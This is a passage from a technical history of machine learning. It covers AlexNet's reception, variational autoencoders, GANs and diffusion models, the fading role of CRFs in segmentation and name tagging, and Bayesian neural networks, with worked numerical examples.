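Krizhevsky presented the result in October 2012 at the European Conference on Computer Vision. Cardon and colleagues open their history with an account of the session from an anonymous French vision researcher interviewed in 2018. He recalled a packed room where the field's leading figures tried to object. Somebody asked whether the model was *invariant*, meaning that it would give the same answer if the object moved within the image. Krizhevsky did not seem to understand the question, and LeCun stood up at the back to answer it. Li asked LeCun whether these models were fundamentally different from the ones he had invented in the 1980s. LeCun replied that they were exactly the same and had won all the competitions.

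The researcher said that his colleagues were stunned to see about ten years of careful refinement "more or less thrown out the window". They believed that a designer should be able to explain why each part of a vision system was there, and the winner was a black box. However, he was recalling events from more than five years earlier, and he had taken part in the revival himself. He gave the winning error as 17 per cent and the next best as about 27, but the published figures were 15.3 and 26.2.

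Other participants also described the earlier resistance. According to the 2017 reprint, the leading computer vision conference had rejected a paper by LeCun and his collaborators because it used neural networks and therefore offered no insight into how to design a vision system. LeCun said on Reddit that his group had set records in pedestrian detection, road-sign recognition and other tasks while the vision community paid little attention. Until 2013 it was very hard to get papers on convolutional networks into the main vision conferences. He attributed this partly to the standard benchmarks, whose small training sets meant that his networks did only fairly well. He also said that many senior people in the field had been very welcoming.

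Resistance did not last long after the result came out. LeCun's explanation was that "in the end people are swayed by results". The reprint says that the field switched to deep networks over the next year or two, and that by 2015 their error had fallen by another factor of three. It gives ImageNet much of the credit.

### An infinitely deep network

In 2010, users of neural networks still had to choose the number of layers and units themselves. *Learning the Structure of Deep Sparse Graphical Models* (2010), by Ryan Adams, Hanna Wallach and Zoubin Ghahramani, proposed using Bayes' rule to infer both from data. Ghahramani was one of the best-known Bayesians in machine learning.

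Their prior covered networks of unlimited width and depth. It built on the *Indian buffet process*, a relative of the Chinese restaurant process in which each customer picks several dishes instead of one table. The first customer takes a random number of dishes, α on average. In the simplest version, customer number *j* takes each existing dish with probability *m*/*j*, where *m* is the number of earlier customers who took it, and then adds α/*j* new dishes on average. If α is 3, the third customer has a 2/3 chance of taking a dish that both predecessors chose, and adds one new dish on average.

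The customers represent the units in one layer, the dishes represent the units in the layer above, and a customer's choice of a dish represents a link between the two units. Adams and his colleagues then made the dishes of one restaurant the customers of the next, and repeated this to add further layers. With α at 3, a layer of 5 units has about 6.9 units above it on average, while a layer of 100 has only about 15.6. The layer above one with more than eight units therefore tends to be narrower, and any layer may have nothing above it, which ends the network. Adams and his colleagues proved that this happens with probability one, so the prior produces finite networks even though it is defined over infinite ones.

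The method could also learn each unit's type. It added random noise to a unit's input before passing it through an S-shaped function, so the unit varied smoothly when there was little noise and behaved like an on-off switch when there was a lot. A sampler estimated the amount of noise along with the rest of the network. In each round it redrew the hidden units, weights and links, and proposed adding or removing units and whole layers.

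Adams and colleagues tested the method on three sets of images by hiding the bottom half of each test image and asking the model to fill it in. For handwritten digits, they trained on 50 examples of each digit, and a typical network had three hidden layers of about 120, 100 and 70 units. For 1,965 video frames of a single face, the typical widths were 260, 120 and 35. The model produced reasonable reconstructions after a few hours of computing. The pattern of links also varied with the data, giving small local features for the digits and features that covered most of the image for the single face. Adams and colleagues took this as strong evidence that a fixed structure cannot suit every data set. They showed their reconstructions as pictures, without scores against other methods, and said they did not expect to compete with carefully tuned networks on supervised tasks.

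The paper won a best-paper award at AISTATS, a conference on AI and statistics, but was then largely forgotten, though a small line of work followed, including *The Indian Chefs Process* (2020). In *A Retrospective for "Learning the structure of deep sparse graphical models"* (2019), Ghahramani says he is really proud of the paper and explains what he thinks went wrong. The world had become very practical, and other researchers were starting to beat benchmarks with ordinary networks, backpropagation, large data sets and graphics processors. His team's method was slow, and it did unsupervised learning, which is hard to score. He recalls that supervised learning seemed boring at the time. Readers also had to understand two separate branches of machine learning in depth. He concluded that simple ideas with working code spread much further, because people can use the code without understanding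 it.

He also blames a bandwagon effect. Once somebody cites a paper in some context, others copy the citation, even if a better paper exists. Ghahramani notes that the Chinese restaurant process, which is no longer very fashionable, works the same way. Under this process, a paper with 90 citations would be nine times as likely to get the next one as a paper with 10.

Of the two explanations, the practical one is more convincing. A rich-get-richer process multiplies early advantages, so the best-paper award should have helped. The bandwagon may explain why one of two similar papers becomes the standard reference, but the method of Adams and his colleagues was hard to run on the problems that people were starting to care about. Pretraining with Boltzmann machines had equally Bayesian origins, but it spread because users could discard the probability theory after the first stage and keep a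 fast network. Users of the Adams method couldn't do this, since its answers came from averaging over many sampled networks. Ghahramani still thinks that a simplified version, running on graphics processors, might help with the search for good network architectures, a problem that other researchers have since taken up with new algorithms.

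## Variational autoencoders and their successors, 2013 to 2026

The infinitely deep network of Adams and his colleagues needed slow sampling to produce its answers. A few years later, two groups independently found a way to train a deep latent-variable model with ordinary backpropagation. Kingma and Welling described it in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes* in December 2013. In January 2014, Rezende, Mohamed and Wierstra at Google DeepMind in London published nearly the same method in *Stochastic Backpropagation and Approximate Inference in Deep Generative Models*.

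Both groups wanted a model in which a neural network turns latent variables into data. To generate a picture of a digit, the model draws a few dozen numbers, *z*, from a standard Gaussian distribution and passes them through the network, which outputs a probability for each pixel. Both steps are simple, but together they can represent a very complicated distribution over pictures.

It is hard to infer which *z* produced a given picture *x*. Because every *z* goes through the network, there is no formula for the integral that gives the probability of *x* or for the usual mean-field updates. Gibbs sampling and similar methods need a separate run for each picture, and another each time the weights change. Drawing *z* from the prior is also inefficient. Rezende and his colleagues found that even with two latent variables, very few draws landed in the region that could explain a given digit.

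### The encoder and the decoder

The remedy was to train a second network to guess which values of *z* could have produced a given picture. *The Helmholtz Machine* (Dayan, Hinton and colleagues, 1995) introduced this idea and proposed fitting such models by maximising an easily computed lower bound on the probability of the data. The *wake-sleep algorithm*, published the same year by mostly the same people, trained the two networks in alternation. In the wake phase, the guessing network proposed hidden values for a real example, and the generating network learned to reproduce the example from them. In the sleep phase, the generating network invented an example, and the guessing network learned to recover the hidden values behind it.

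Wake-sleep handles on-off hidden units easily, but as Kingma and Welling point out, its two phases optimise different objectives, which together do not maximise a bound on the probability of the data. The recognition network also learns from examples generated by the model, which look nothing like the data early in training.

A *variational autoencoder* (VAE) trains both networks on one objective, the ELBO. Its *encoder* takes an example *x* and outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each latent variable. These define the approximate posterior, q(*z* | *x*). Its *decoder* takes a value of *z* and outputs a distribution over the data, p(*x* | *z*). In the form that Blei and colleagues use, the ELBO is

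ELBO = average of log p(*x* | *z*) over q(*z* | *x*) − KL(q(*z* | *x*) ‖ p(*z*))

The average is the *reconstruction term*, because it depends on how well the decoder rebuilds the example from its code. For one latent variable with a standard Gaussian prior, the divergence has an exact formula:

KL = ½ (μ² + σ² − 1 − log σ²)

With μ = 1 and σ = 0.5, the divergence is ½ (1 + 0.25 − 1 + 1.386) = 0.818 *nats*, the unit of information for natural logarithms, or about 1.2 bits. If the encoder outputs μ = 0 and σ = 1 for every example, the divergence is zero and the code contains no information about the example.

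Without the divergence, the model would be an ordinary autoencoder with noise that training could shrink away. The encoder could then place each picture's code far from the others, and a random draw from the prior would usually fall in a gap that the decoder had not been trained on. The divergence penalizes this, so the codes stay near the origin and overlap, and a random draw is more likely to decode into something plausible.

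A variational autoencoder uses one encoder for all examples, which is called *amortised inference*. Suppose a model has 20 latent variables for each of 60,000 digits. Standard variational inference would store a mean and standard deviation for every variable of every digit, 2.4 million numbers in all, and would run a new search for each new digit. An encoder with 500 hidden units, the size Kingma and Welling used for digits, has about 413,000 weights however many digits there are, and it encodes a new digit in a single pass. However, the shared network may fit a particular example worse than a separate search would.

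### The reparameterisation trick

Training requires the gradient of the ELBO with respect to the weights of both networks. The decoder's gradient is easy to estimate by drawing a *z* and using backpropagation. The encoder's is harder, because its weights determine the distribution of *z*, and backpropagation cannot pass through a random draw.

The older solution is the *score-function estimator*, also known as REINFORCE. It rests on the identity

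slope of the average of f(*z*) = average of f(*z*) × slope of log q(*z*)

which holds for almost any f and any q. But the estimator uses only the values of f and ignores its slope, so it is noisy. Kingma and Welling called it "impractical for our purposes".

Their alternative, the *reparameterisation trick*, moves the randomness outside the network. Instead of drawing *z* from a Gaussian with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the program draws ε from a standard Gaussian and computes

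*z* = μ + σ × ε

*z* has the same distribution, but it is now an ordinary function of μ and σ. Its derivative is 1 with respect to μ and ε with respect to σ, so backpropagation can continue into the encoder.

*Monte Carlo Gradient Estimation in Machine Learning* (Mohamed, Rosca and colleagues, 2019) examines a quadratic case that can be worked by hand. Suppose *z* has mean μ and variance 1, and we want the slope of the average of *z*² with respect to μ at μ = 1. The average is μ² + 1, so the slope is 2. For a single draw, the score-function estimate is *z*² × (*z* − 1) and the reparameterised estimate is 2*z*.

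| ε | *z* | Score-function estimate | Reparameterised estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | −1 | −2 | −2 |
| −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 1 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 3 | 18 | 6 |

Both estimators average 2 over many draws. The variance of a single estimate is 30 for the score function estimator and 4 for the reparameterised one, so the score function estimator needs 7.5 times as many draws for the same accuracy.

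Subtracting a constant from f leaves the score-function estimate correct on average and can reduce its variance. The best constant here is 4, which reduces the variance to 14. But the gap between the score-function and reparameterised estimates widens with more latent variables. If f is the sum of the squares of 100 latent variables, the score-function estimate for one of the means has a variance of 608 even with the best constant, while the reparameterised estimate still has a variance of 4. Rezende and colleagues found more generally that the variance of REINFORCE grows in proportion to the number of latent variables, while the variance of their method stays below a fixed limit.

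Mohamed and colleagues show that this ranking can reverse when f has a very sharp peak, making the reparameterised estimate the noisier of the two. The reparameterised estimate also requires a differentiable f and a continuous *z*, which rules out discrete choices such as which topic a word belongs to. Researchers were still working on the discrete case in October 2026, when *Extending Pathwise Gradients to Discrete Random Variables via Finite-Order Relaxation* (2026) proposed a way to extend the method to it.

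### One step of training

In a toy VAE, the data point is a single number, *x* = 2, and there is one latent variable, *z*. The decoder multiplies *z* by a weight of 1.5 and adds Gaussian noise with variance 1.

1. The encoder reads *x* and outputs μ = 1 and σ = 0.5.
2. The program draws ε = 0.4 and computes *z* = 1 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 1.2.
3. The decoder predicts 1.5 × 1.2 = 1.8, which is 0.2 too low.
4. Backpropagation finds the slopes of the reconstruction term. They are 0.2 × 1.2 = 0.24 for the decoder's weight, 0.2 × 1.5 = 0.3 for μ and 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12 for σ.
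5. The program subtracts the slopes of the divergence, which are μ = 1 and σ − 1/σ = −1.5. The slopes of the ELBO are therefore −0.7 for μ and 1.62 for σ.
6. A small step along these slopes raises the decoder's weight and changes the encoder's weights so that μ falls and σ rises.

This model is simple enough that its posterior can be computed exactly. The mean is 0.92 and the standard deviation is 0.55, so the step moved both encoder outputs in the right direction using one random draw. Averaged over ε, the ELBO before the step was −2.143, just below the true log p(*x*) of −2.124.

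In a real model, the program does this for a small random batch of examples at a time. Kingma and Welling found that a single draw of ε per example was enough if the batch was large enough, for instance 100. Because both networks are trained to increase the same ELBO, training improves the model and the inference together, which their later textbook, *An Introduction to Variational Autoencoders* (2019), calls "two for one". Software that automates backpropagation computes the slopes, so nobody has to derive an update for a new decoder.

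### The first experiments

Kingma and Welling tested the method on handwritten digits and on the same video frames of one face that Adams and colleagues had used. They compared it with wake-sleep, using the same encoder for both, and the VAE learned considerably faster and reached a higher ELBO in every experiment. Training took 20 to 40 minutes per million examples on an ordinary processor. Unnecessary latent variables did not cause overfitting, which they attributed to the divergence term.

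They also tried a method that sampled each example's latent variables separately, but it was too slow to use on the full set of digits. Their estimates of the probability of the data became unreliable beyond a handful of latent variables, so they compared the methods on that measure using networks with only three.

Rezende and colleagues reported test scores on a set of black-and-white digit images that other groups had also used. The table gives the average negative log-probability of a test image in nats, so lower is better. A model that treated each of the 784 pixels as a fair coin toss would score 543.

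| Model | Score on test digits |
|---|---|
| Factor analysis (a linear latent-variable model) | 106.0 |
| Wake-sleep | 91.3 |
| Rezende and colleagues, independent latent variables in q | 87.3 |
| Rezende and colleagues, correlated latent variables in q | 86.6 |
| Restricted Boltzmann machine (approximate) | 86.3 |
| Best network that predicts pixels one at a time | 85.1 |
| Deep belief network (approximate) | 84.6 |

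The new model improved on wake-sleep by 4.7 nats, which means that it gave a typical test image about 110 times the probability. But the deep belief network, the type of model that had started the revival in 2006, still scored better. Rezende and his colleagues described their own result as competitive. The new method's appeal was its convenience, because it gave a fast encoder, direct sampling and a single objective.

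Their model could also fill in missing data. They deleted 60 or 80 per cent of an image's pixels, encoded what remained, decoded it, put the decoder's values in the gaps and repeated the process. The completions were mostly good, though an ambiguous 9 could turn into a 7.

Doersch wrote in *Tutorial on Variational Autoencoders* (2016) that within three years VAEs had become one of the most popular ways to learn complicated distributions without labels. The tutorial assumes no knowledge of variational Bayesian methods, so a VAE user needed to know only one branch of machine learning, whereas the infinitely deep network had required knowledge of two.

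### Blurred images

VAE samples tended to look blurred, and *An Introduction to Variational Autoencoders* traces this to the objective. The objective penalizes a model enormously for giving a real example almost no probability, but very little for giving probability to examples that never occur. When the model is too simple to fit the data exactly, training therefore spreads its probability too widely.

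If half the data points are −1 and half are 1, the best-fitting single Gaussian has mean 0 and variance 1. Its most probable value is 0, which never appears in the data. Similarly, if an edge in an image could fall in either of two places and the code does not specify which, the decoder's best prediction for the pixels in between is grey. The textbook's remedy is a more flexible encoder or decoder.

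### Posterior collapse

A more flexible decoder can also cause *posterior collapse*, in which the encoder outputs the prior for every example and the decoder's output stops depending on some or all of the latent variables. Samuel Bowman and colleagues encountered this with a VAE for sentences in *Generating Sentences from a Continuous Space* (2015). Their decoder was a recurrent network, which predicts each word from the words before it and can write passable sentences without using *z*. The trained model stored very little information in *z*.

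They then deleted some of the previous words from the decoder's input, so that it needed the code. The divergence rose and the sentences became more varied. When they deleted too many words, the sentences became repetitive or ungrammatical.

Most researchers attributed posterior collapse to the divergence term, which is smallest when the code *z* carries no information about the input. Early in training the decoder makes poor use of *z*, so the easiest way to reduce the loss is to empty the code, and the model then has trouble recovering. Junxian He and colleagues, in *Lagging Inference Networks and Posterior Collapse in Variational Autoencoders* (2019), instead attributed the collapse to an encoder that lags behind the true posterior early in training.

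In *Don't Blame the ELBO! A Linear VAE Perspective on Posterior Collapse* (2019), Lucas, Tucker and colleagues showed that collapse can occur without either cause. They studied VAEs in which both networks are linear, like the toy model above, so the exact probability of the data has a formula. They proved that the ELBO adds no false peaks to those already in log p(*x*). Some of these peaks are collapsed solutions, and whether training can leave them depends on the decoder's noise.

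Suppose the data vary with a variance of 4 in one direction and 0.5 in another, and the noise variance is fixed at 1. The best weight for each direction satisfies

weight² = data variance − noise variance

if that is positive, and is zero otherwise. The model learns the first direction with a squared weight of 3 and leaves the second at zero, because the noise already accounts for more variation than the data contain. With a noise variance of 0.1, it learns both. Lucas and his colleagues therefore recommended learning the noise along with everything else, and their experiments with deep VAEs pointed the same way. The proof covers only linear networks, so a powerful decoder of the kind Bowman used may still collapse for the more familiar reason.

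Several remedies act on the divergence directly:

- *Annealing* multiplies the divergence by a weight that rises from 0 to 1 during training, so the decoder learns to use the code before it costs anything. Lucas and colleagues found that the posterior typically collapsed again once the weight reached 1.
- *Free bits* charges each group of latent variables a minimum, whether or not it uses it. With a minimum of 0.5 nats, the variable with μ = 1 and σ = 0.5 still costs 0.818, while one that costs 0.1 is charged 0.5, so emptying it saves nothing. Kingma helped invent this method, and his textbook reports good results for minimums from 0.125 to 2 nats. Lucas and his colleagues cite reports that it makes training less stable.
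- *Delta-VAEs* restrict the encoder so that it can never match the prior. If σ could not exceed 0.5, for example, every latent variable would cost at least 0.318 nats, and training would have nothing to lose by storing something in it.

van den Oord, Vinyals and Kavukcuoglu (2017), in *Neural Discrete Representation Learning*, changed the code itself. Their *VQ-VAE* replaces each output of the encoder with the nearest entry in a learned list of vectors, so that a picture becomes a grid of entry numbers. During this stage every entry costs the same, and an empty code has no advantage. A second network then learns which grids are likely, predicting one entry after another, and takes the place of the fixed Gaussian prior. The combination produced high-quality images, video and speech. Splitting the work between a compressor and a separately trained prior turned out to matter more than the discrete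 codes did.

### Generative adversarial networks

By then most researchers who wanted realistic images had moved to another method. Ian Goodfellow and colleagues at the University of Montreal introduced the *generative adversarial network* (GAN) in 2014. Its *generator* turns random noise into an image, as a VAE's decoder does. There is no encoder and no likelihood. A second network, the *discriminator*, receives a mixture of real and generated images and estimates the probability that each is real. The two networks train against each other on

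average of log D(*x*) over real images + average of log(1 − D(G(*z*))) over random noise

where the discriminator D tries to raise the total and the generator G tries to lower it. For a fixed generator, the best possible discriminator is

D(*x*) = p_data(*x*) / (p_data(*x*) + p_G(*x*))

If the generator reproduces the data exactly, this is one-half everywhere and the discriminator can only guess.

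Data that are half −1 and half 1 show why GANs produced sharp images and why they were hard to train. A generator that outputs 0 fails because no real example is 0, so the discriminator gives it zero probability of being real. A generator that always outputs 1 does much better. Half of the real data and all of the generated data are at 1, so the discriminator gives that output a probability of 0.5 / (0.5 + 1), or one-third. But the generator misses half the data, a failure called *mode collapse*. It can improve its score by switching to −1, which the discriminator still classifies as real. The discriminator then adjusts, and the cycle may repeat indefinitely.

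After attending the 2016 NIPS conference, Lawrence wrote in *Post NIPS Reflections* that GANs were "obviously a big trend" and wondered how far they would spread beyond images. Models trained without labels can usually cope with missing data, which matters in medicine, where most measurements are missing for most patients. But the original GAN cannot infer a latent code from a partial record.

VAEs trailed generative adversarial networks in image quality. By 2019 one such network, Nvidia's StyleGAN, was generating photorealistic faces of about a million pixels. Researchers usually compare image generators by *Fréchet inception distance* (FID), which measures how much the features an image-classification network extracts from generated images differ statistically from those it extracts from real ones. A lower score is better. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, Nvidia's NVAE, a very deep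 VAE from 2020, scored about 23, while a version of StyleGAN from the same year scored 2.9.

Evaluating models by FID favoured GANs, because FID does not test whether a model can assign a probability to an image or infer its latent variables. But most people wanted realistic images, and research moved in that direction.

### Diffusion models

*Diffusion models*, which overtook GANs, are latent-variable models. Jascha Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues proposed them in 2015, but the models attracted little attention until Jonathan Ho, Ajay Jain and Pieter Abbeel of the University of California, Berkeley, made them work well in 2020.

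A diffusion model adds noise to an image in many small steps, 1,000 in Ho's version, until almost nothing of the image is left. A network learns to undo each step. To generate an image, the program starts from pure noise and uses the network to undo the steps one at a time, from last to first.

The noisy versions of the image are latent variables, and the process that adds the noise is an encoder. Each step shrinks the image slightly and adds Gaussian noise:

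*x*ₜ = √(1 − βₜ) × *x*ₜ₋₁ + √βₜ × ε

A diffusion model adds noise to data using the reparameterisation formula, with a mean and standard deviation that the designer sets in advance instead of training a network to choose them. It is therefore a VAE with many layers of latent variables and a fixed encoder.

| | VAE | Diffusion model |
|---|---|---|
| Latent variables | one short code | a sequence of noisy images, each as large as the original |
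| Encoder | a trained network | a fixed recipe for adding noise |
| Decoder | a network that runs once | one network that runs at every step |
| Prior | standard Gaussian | standard Gaussian for the noisiest image |
| Objective | ELBO | ELBO, usually with different weights on its terms |

Its ELBO has the same form as a VAE's, with one divergence for each layer:

ELBO = average of log p(*x*₀ | *x*₁) − KL(q(*x*_T | *x*₀) ‖ p(*x*_T)) − sum over *t* of the average of KL(q(*x*ₜ₋₁ | *x*ₜ, *x*₀) ‖ p(*x*ₜ₋₁ | *x*ₜ))

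Here *x*₀ is the image, *x*_T is the noisiest version and the sum runs from *t* = 2 to T. The divergence from the prior has no trainable parameters. It is almost zero because in Ho's version *x*_T keeps only about 0.6 per cent of the original signal. Each divergence in the sum compares two Gaussians. If both have the same fixed variance, the divergence is proportional to the squared distance between their means.

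Ho and his colleagues rewrote that distance as an error in guessing the noise. Adding Gaussian noise in several small steps is equivalent to adding it in one larger step, so the program can jump straight to any noise level. For example, if a pixel has the value 0.8 and the chosen level multiplies the signal by 0.6 and the noise by 0.8, the noisy pixel equals 0.48 plus 0.8 times the noise.

1. Draw ε = 0.5. The noisy pixel is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.88.
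2. Give the network the noisy image and the noise level, and ask it for ε. Suppose it answers 0.4.
3. Use the squared error, 0.1² = 0.01, as the loss. The network's guess implies a clean pixel of (0.88 − 0.8 × 0.4) / 0.6 = 0.93.

A diffusion model trains on only one randomly chosen noise level per example, so a model with 1,000 levels takes no more compute per training step than a model with one. Because the encoder is fixed, it cannot drift towards the prior during training and stop encoding information about the input, as a VAE's encoder can. Blurring is also less of a problem, since each step removes only a little noise and a Gaussian approximates the possible less noisy versions well.

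Ho's version scored 3.2 on CIFAR-10, close to the best GANs, but only after he and his colleagues dropped the weights that the ELBO puts on the different noise levels. Dropping them made training concentrate on the noisier, harder levels. With the ELBO's own weights, the model gave the data a slightly higher probability but made worse pictures, scoring 13.5, so judging by likelihood alone would have favored it.

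In 2021 Prafulla Dhariwal and Alex Nichol of OpenAI published "Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis." On 256-by-256-pixel ImageNet images, their model had a Fréchet inception distance (lower is better) of 4.59, against 6.95 for BigGAN, the leading GAN on that data set. It also covered more of the variety in the data. Training was steadier than for a GAN because the loss was a squared error and there was no competing network to balance.

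Ho's diffusion model was slow. Jiaming Song, Chenlin Meng and Stefano Ermon of Stanford estimated that it took about 20 hours to generate 50,000 tiny images on one graphics processor, while a GAN needed less than a minute. They cut the number of steps from 1,000 to between 20 and 100 by skipping most of the noise levels.

### Latent diffusion

Robin Rombach and colleagues, mainly at LMU Munich, reduced the computation needed further in a paper they presented in 2022. Most of the data in a photograph describes fine texture that people barely notice, and a diffusion model working on pixels uses much of its computation on that texture. The team first trained an autoencoder to compress images, then trained the diffusion model on the compressed codes. This method, *latent diffusion*, is the basis of Stable Diffusion, the image generator released in August 2022.

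Stable Diffusion represents a 512 by 512 pixel image in three colours (786,432 numbers) as a code of 64 by 64 positions with four numbers each (16,384 numbers). The diffusion model therefore handles 48 times fewer numbers at every step, and the decoder runs once at the end.

The compressor in Stable Diffusion is technically a VAE, but Rombach's team multiplied its divergence term by about one millionth. That is enough to stop the codes from spreading without limit but far too little to make them match the prior, so decoding a code drawn from a standard Gaussian would not give a sensible picture. The diffusion model supplies the prior instead, much as the second network does in a VQ-VAE. The team also trained the decoder against a discriminator to keep its output sharp. Stable Diffusion thus combines a VAE, a diffusion model and the adversarial training of a GAN.

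In 2024 the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR, 2024) gave its first Test of Time award to Kingma and Welling for their work on variational autoencoders, after its chairs reviewed papers from 2013 and 2014 for lasting influence. The citation credits them with combining deep learning and scalable probabilistic inference, and names the concurrent work of Rezende and his colleagues. *Announcing the NeurIPS 2024 Test of Time Paper Awards* (Belgrave, Fan and colleagues, 2024) explains that the NeurIPS organisers made an exception that year and chose two papers, one of which was Goodfellow's on GANs.

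### VAEs in 2025 and 2026

VAEs are now most often used for compression inside a larger generator. Open video models such as Alibaba's Wan, released in February 2025, use a VAE that shrinks each frame by a factor of eight in height and width and merges about four frames into one. The diffusion model cannot restore detail that the VAE has discarded, which limits the quality of the result, especially in small text and distant faces. In 2024, Stable Diffusion 3 therefore increased the numbers stored per position in the compressed image from four to 16, which preserved more detail but gave the diffusion model a harder distribution to learn.

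The VAE's place in image generators is not secure. In October 2025, Boyang Zheng and colleagues at New York University replaced its encoder with a pretrained image-recognition network. They kept that network's weights fixed and trained only a decoder to turn its outputs back into pixels. Their system generated better ImageNet pictures than comparable systems with a VAE.

Researchers also still use VAEs when they want to study the latent variables themselves. Biologists use scVI, which Romain Lopez and colleagues at Berkeley published in 2018, to analyse the activity of thousands of genes in individual cells. Its decoder outputs a distribution suited to gene counts and receives a label for the laboratory batch each cell came from, so the latent variables can describe the cell's type and state without also having to record its batch. This suits biologists better than a GAN, which would generate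 convincing fake cells, because they want to know what real cells have in common.

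## What became of Bayesian methods and graphical models after 2012

The VAE remained in use because it performed inference with a neural network. Most graphical models fared worse. In several fields, researchers first used them to correct a neural network's output, then found that better networks needed less correction. Image segmentation is the easiest example to follow because one research group published scores at every stage.

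### Image segmentation

Segmentation means labelling every pixel in an image, for example as bird, sofa or background. A common test, PASCAL VOC 2012, has 20 object classes plus background. Its score is *mean intersection over union*. For each class, this is the number of pixels that both the program and the human annotators assigned to that class, divided by the number that either did. The final score is the average over all classes. If a bird covers 100 pixels and the program marks 100, of which 80 are right, the score for birds is 80/120, or 67 per cent.

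*Semantic Image Segmentation with Deep Convolutional Nets and Fully Connected CRFs* (2014), by Liang-Chieh Chen and colleagues, presented DeepLab, which was built on VGG-16, a convolutional network for classifying whole images. VGG-16 shrinks the image 32-fold in each direction, which helps it recognise a bird anywhere in the picture but loses the bird's outline. DeepLab reduced the shrinkage to eightfold, but its output still gave only the rough position of each object.

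The team sharpened the outlines with a conditional random field (CRF), the type of model that had become standard for tagging words. One of them, Kevin Murphy, had written a leading textbook on probabilistic machine learning. A word-tagging CRF links each label to its neighbours, but this one linked every pixel to every other, which makes about 17 billion pairs in an image of 500 by 375 pixels. It looks for the labelling with the lowest cost:

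cost = sum over pixels of −log P(label) + sum over pairs with different labels of a penalty

P is the network's probability for that label at that pixel. The penalty is largest for two pixels that are close together and similar in colour.

Suppose the network gives a pixel on the edge of a wing a probability of 0.55 for background and 0.45 for bird. Three nearby pixels of the same colour are clearly bird, and each adds a penalty of 0.3 to the background label. One nearby pixel of a different colour is clearly background, and it adds a penalty of 0.05 to the bird label. The CRF adds these penalties to the negative log of each label's probability and picks the label with the lower total. Background totals 0.60 + 0.90 = 1.50 and bird totals 0.80 + 0.05 = 0.85, so the CRF changes the label to bird. In practice all the labels are uncertain at once, so the team used ten rounds of mean-field updates,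 which took about half a second per image.

The table gives scores on the 1,449 validation images.

| System | Network alone | Network and CRF | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014, VGG-16 | 59.80 | 63.74 | 3.94 |
| 2014, VGG-16 with a wider field of view | 62.25 | 67.64 | 5.39 |
| 2016, VGG-16 with filters at several scales | 68.96 | 71.57 | 2.61 |
| 2016, ResNet-101 | 76.35 | 77.69 | 1.34 |
| 2017, ResNet-101 (DeepLabv3) | 79.77 | not tested | |

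The 2014 paper ended with the hope of more joint work between the "two powerful classes of methods". But the CRF's contribution was already shrinking when Chen, Papandreou and colleagues (2016) replaced VGG-16 with the much deeper ResNet-101 in *DeepLab*. Along object edges, ResNet-101 alone was almost as accurate as VGG-16 with a CRF.

A year later, Chen, Papandreou and colleagues (2017) dropped the CRF in *Rethinking Atrous Convolution for Semantic Image Segmentation*. DeepLabv3 scored 79.77, against 77.69 for the best earlier version, which had a CRF and extra training on a second data set. Part of that lead came from averaging predictions over six image sizes and their mirror images, but the new network still scored higher without the averaging, at 78.51. On the official test images the score rose from 79.7 to 85.7, though by then three rival systems had passed 86.

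Chen and colleagues credited the improvement mainly to training a component called batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside the network, and to combining information from several scales. Another change, keeping the annotators' labels at full size, may explain more about the CRF. It raised the score by 1.2 points. Earlier versions had shrunk the labels eightfold before training, which erased the fine outlines that the network was supposed to learn, so part of the CRF's work had probably been to restore that detail.

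The team did not report running DeepLabv3 with a CRF, so the scores don't prove that adding one would not have helped. Judging by the trend, it might have added a point or less. The CRF was also slow. The 2016 network took about an eighth of a second per image on a GPU, and the CRF added half a second on a CPU.

### Sequence labelling

CRFs lasted longer in their original use, finding names in text. A common scheme gives separate labels to the first word of a person's name, its later words, and words outside any name. Some label sequences are impossible, such as a later word of a place name right after the first word of a person's name. A CRF on top of a neural network can learn to rule these out.

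In 2016 Guillaume Lample and colleagues tested whether adding a conditional random field (CRF) helped a recurrent network find names in English news stories. The network read each sentence in both directions. Adding the CRF raised its score, which balances names found against false alarms, by 1.79 points to 90.94 out of 100. Starting from word representations trained on a large body of unlabelled text added 7.31 points.

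Then better pretraining made the CRF optional here too. Google's BERT, a 2018 network pretrained on billions of words, scored 92.8 on the same test without a CRF. BERT already used the whole sentence to predict each word's label, including the words whose labels a CRF would have used. The result was less clear than in segmentation, because another 2018 system, which did use a CRF, scored 93.1.

### Distributions over weights

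Some Bayesians tried to change the network itself. *Bayesian deep learning* took up Radford Neal's idea from the 1990s of averaging the predictions of many plausible networks:

p(*y* | *x*, data) = average of p(*y* | *x*, *w*) over weights *w* drawn from the posterior

If three such networks give the probability of a tumour as 0.99, 0.95 and 0.15, the average is about 0.70, and their disagreement is a warning that a single network would not have provided. The difficulty was now the size of the networks, since even a small modern image classifier has hundreds of thousands of weights. Mean-field variational inference learns a mean and a standard deviation for each weight, which doubles the number of parameters, and it covers only one of the many regions of good weights.

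In 2015, Yarin Gal and Zoubin Ghahramani of Cambridge proposed a method that needed much less computation. It used dropout, a technique AlexNet had made popular, which switches off units at random during training. Gal and Ghahramani showed that training with dropout can be interpreted as variational inference, where the approximate posterior q is the distribution over networks that the random switching produces. The usual training loss corresponds to the ELBO's reconstruction term, and the usual penalty on large weights corresponds to the divergence from the prior. To estimate uncertainty, a user leaves dropout on after training, runs the same input through the network many times and measures the spread of the outputs. This works on networks already trained with dropout, without retraining.

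Ian Osband of Google DeepMind objected in 2016 that the spread of predictions across dropout passes does not behave like that of a posterior. In a network with a single weight and a dropout rate of one-half, half the passes use the learned value and half use zero, whether the network has trained on ten examples or ten million. A posterior would narrow as the data accumulated, but this spread depends largely on a dropout rate that the user chose beforehand.

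Deep ensembles, which Balaji Lakshminarayanan and colleagues at DeepMind introduced in 2016, are simpler still. The user trains the same network several times, often five, from different random starting weights and averages the predictions. The method needs no prior and no new mathematics, and other methods have rarely outperformed it.

### Cold posteriors

By 2020, after at least five years of work on better approximations, there was still no publicly known industrial use of a Bayesian neural network. Wenzel, Roth and colleagues (2020), in *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?*, asked whether the target itself was the problem. They introduced a temperature, *T*:

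p_T(*w* | data) ∝ [p(data | *w*) × p(*w*)]^(1/*T*)

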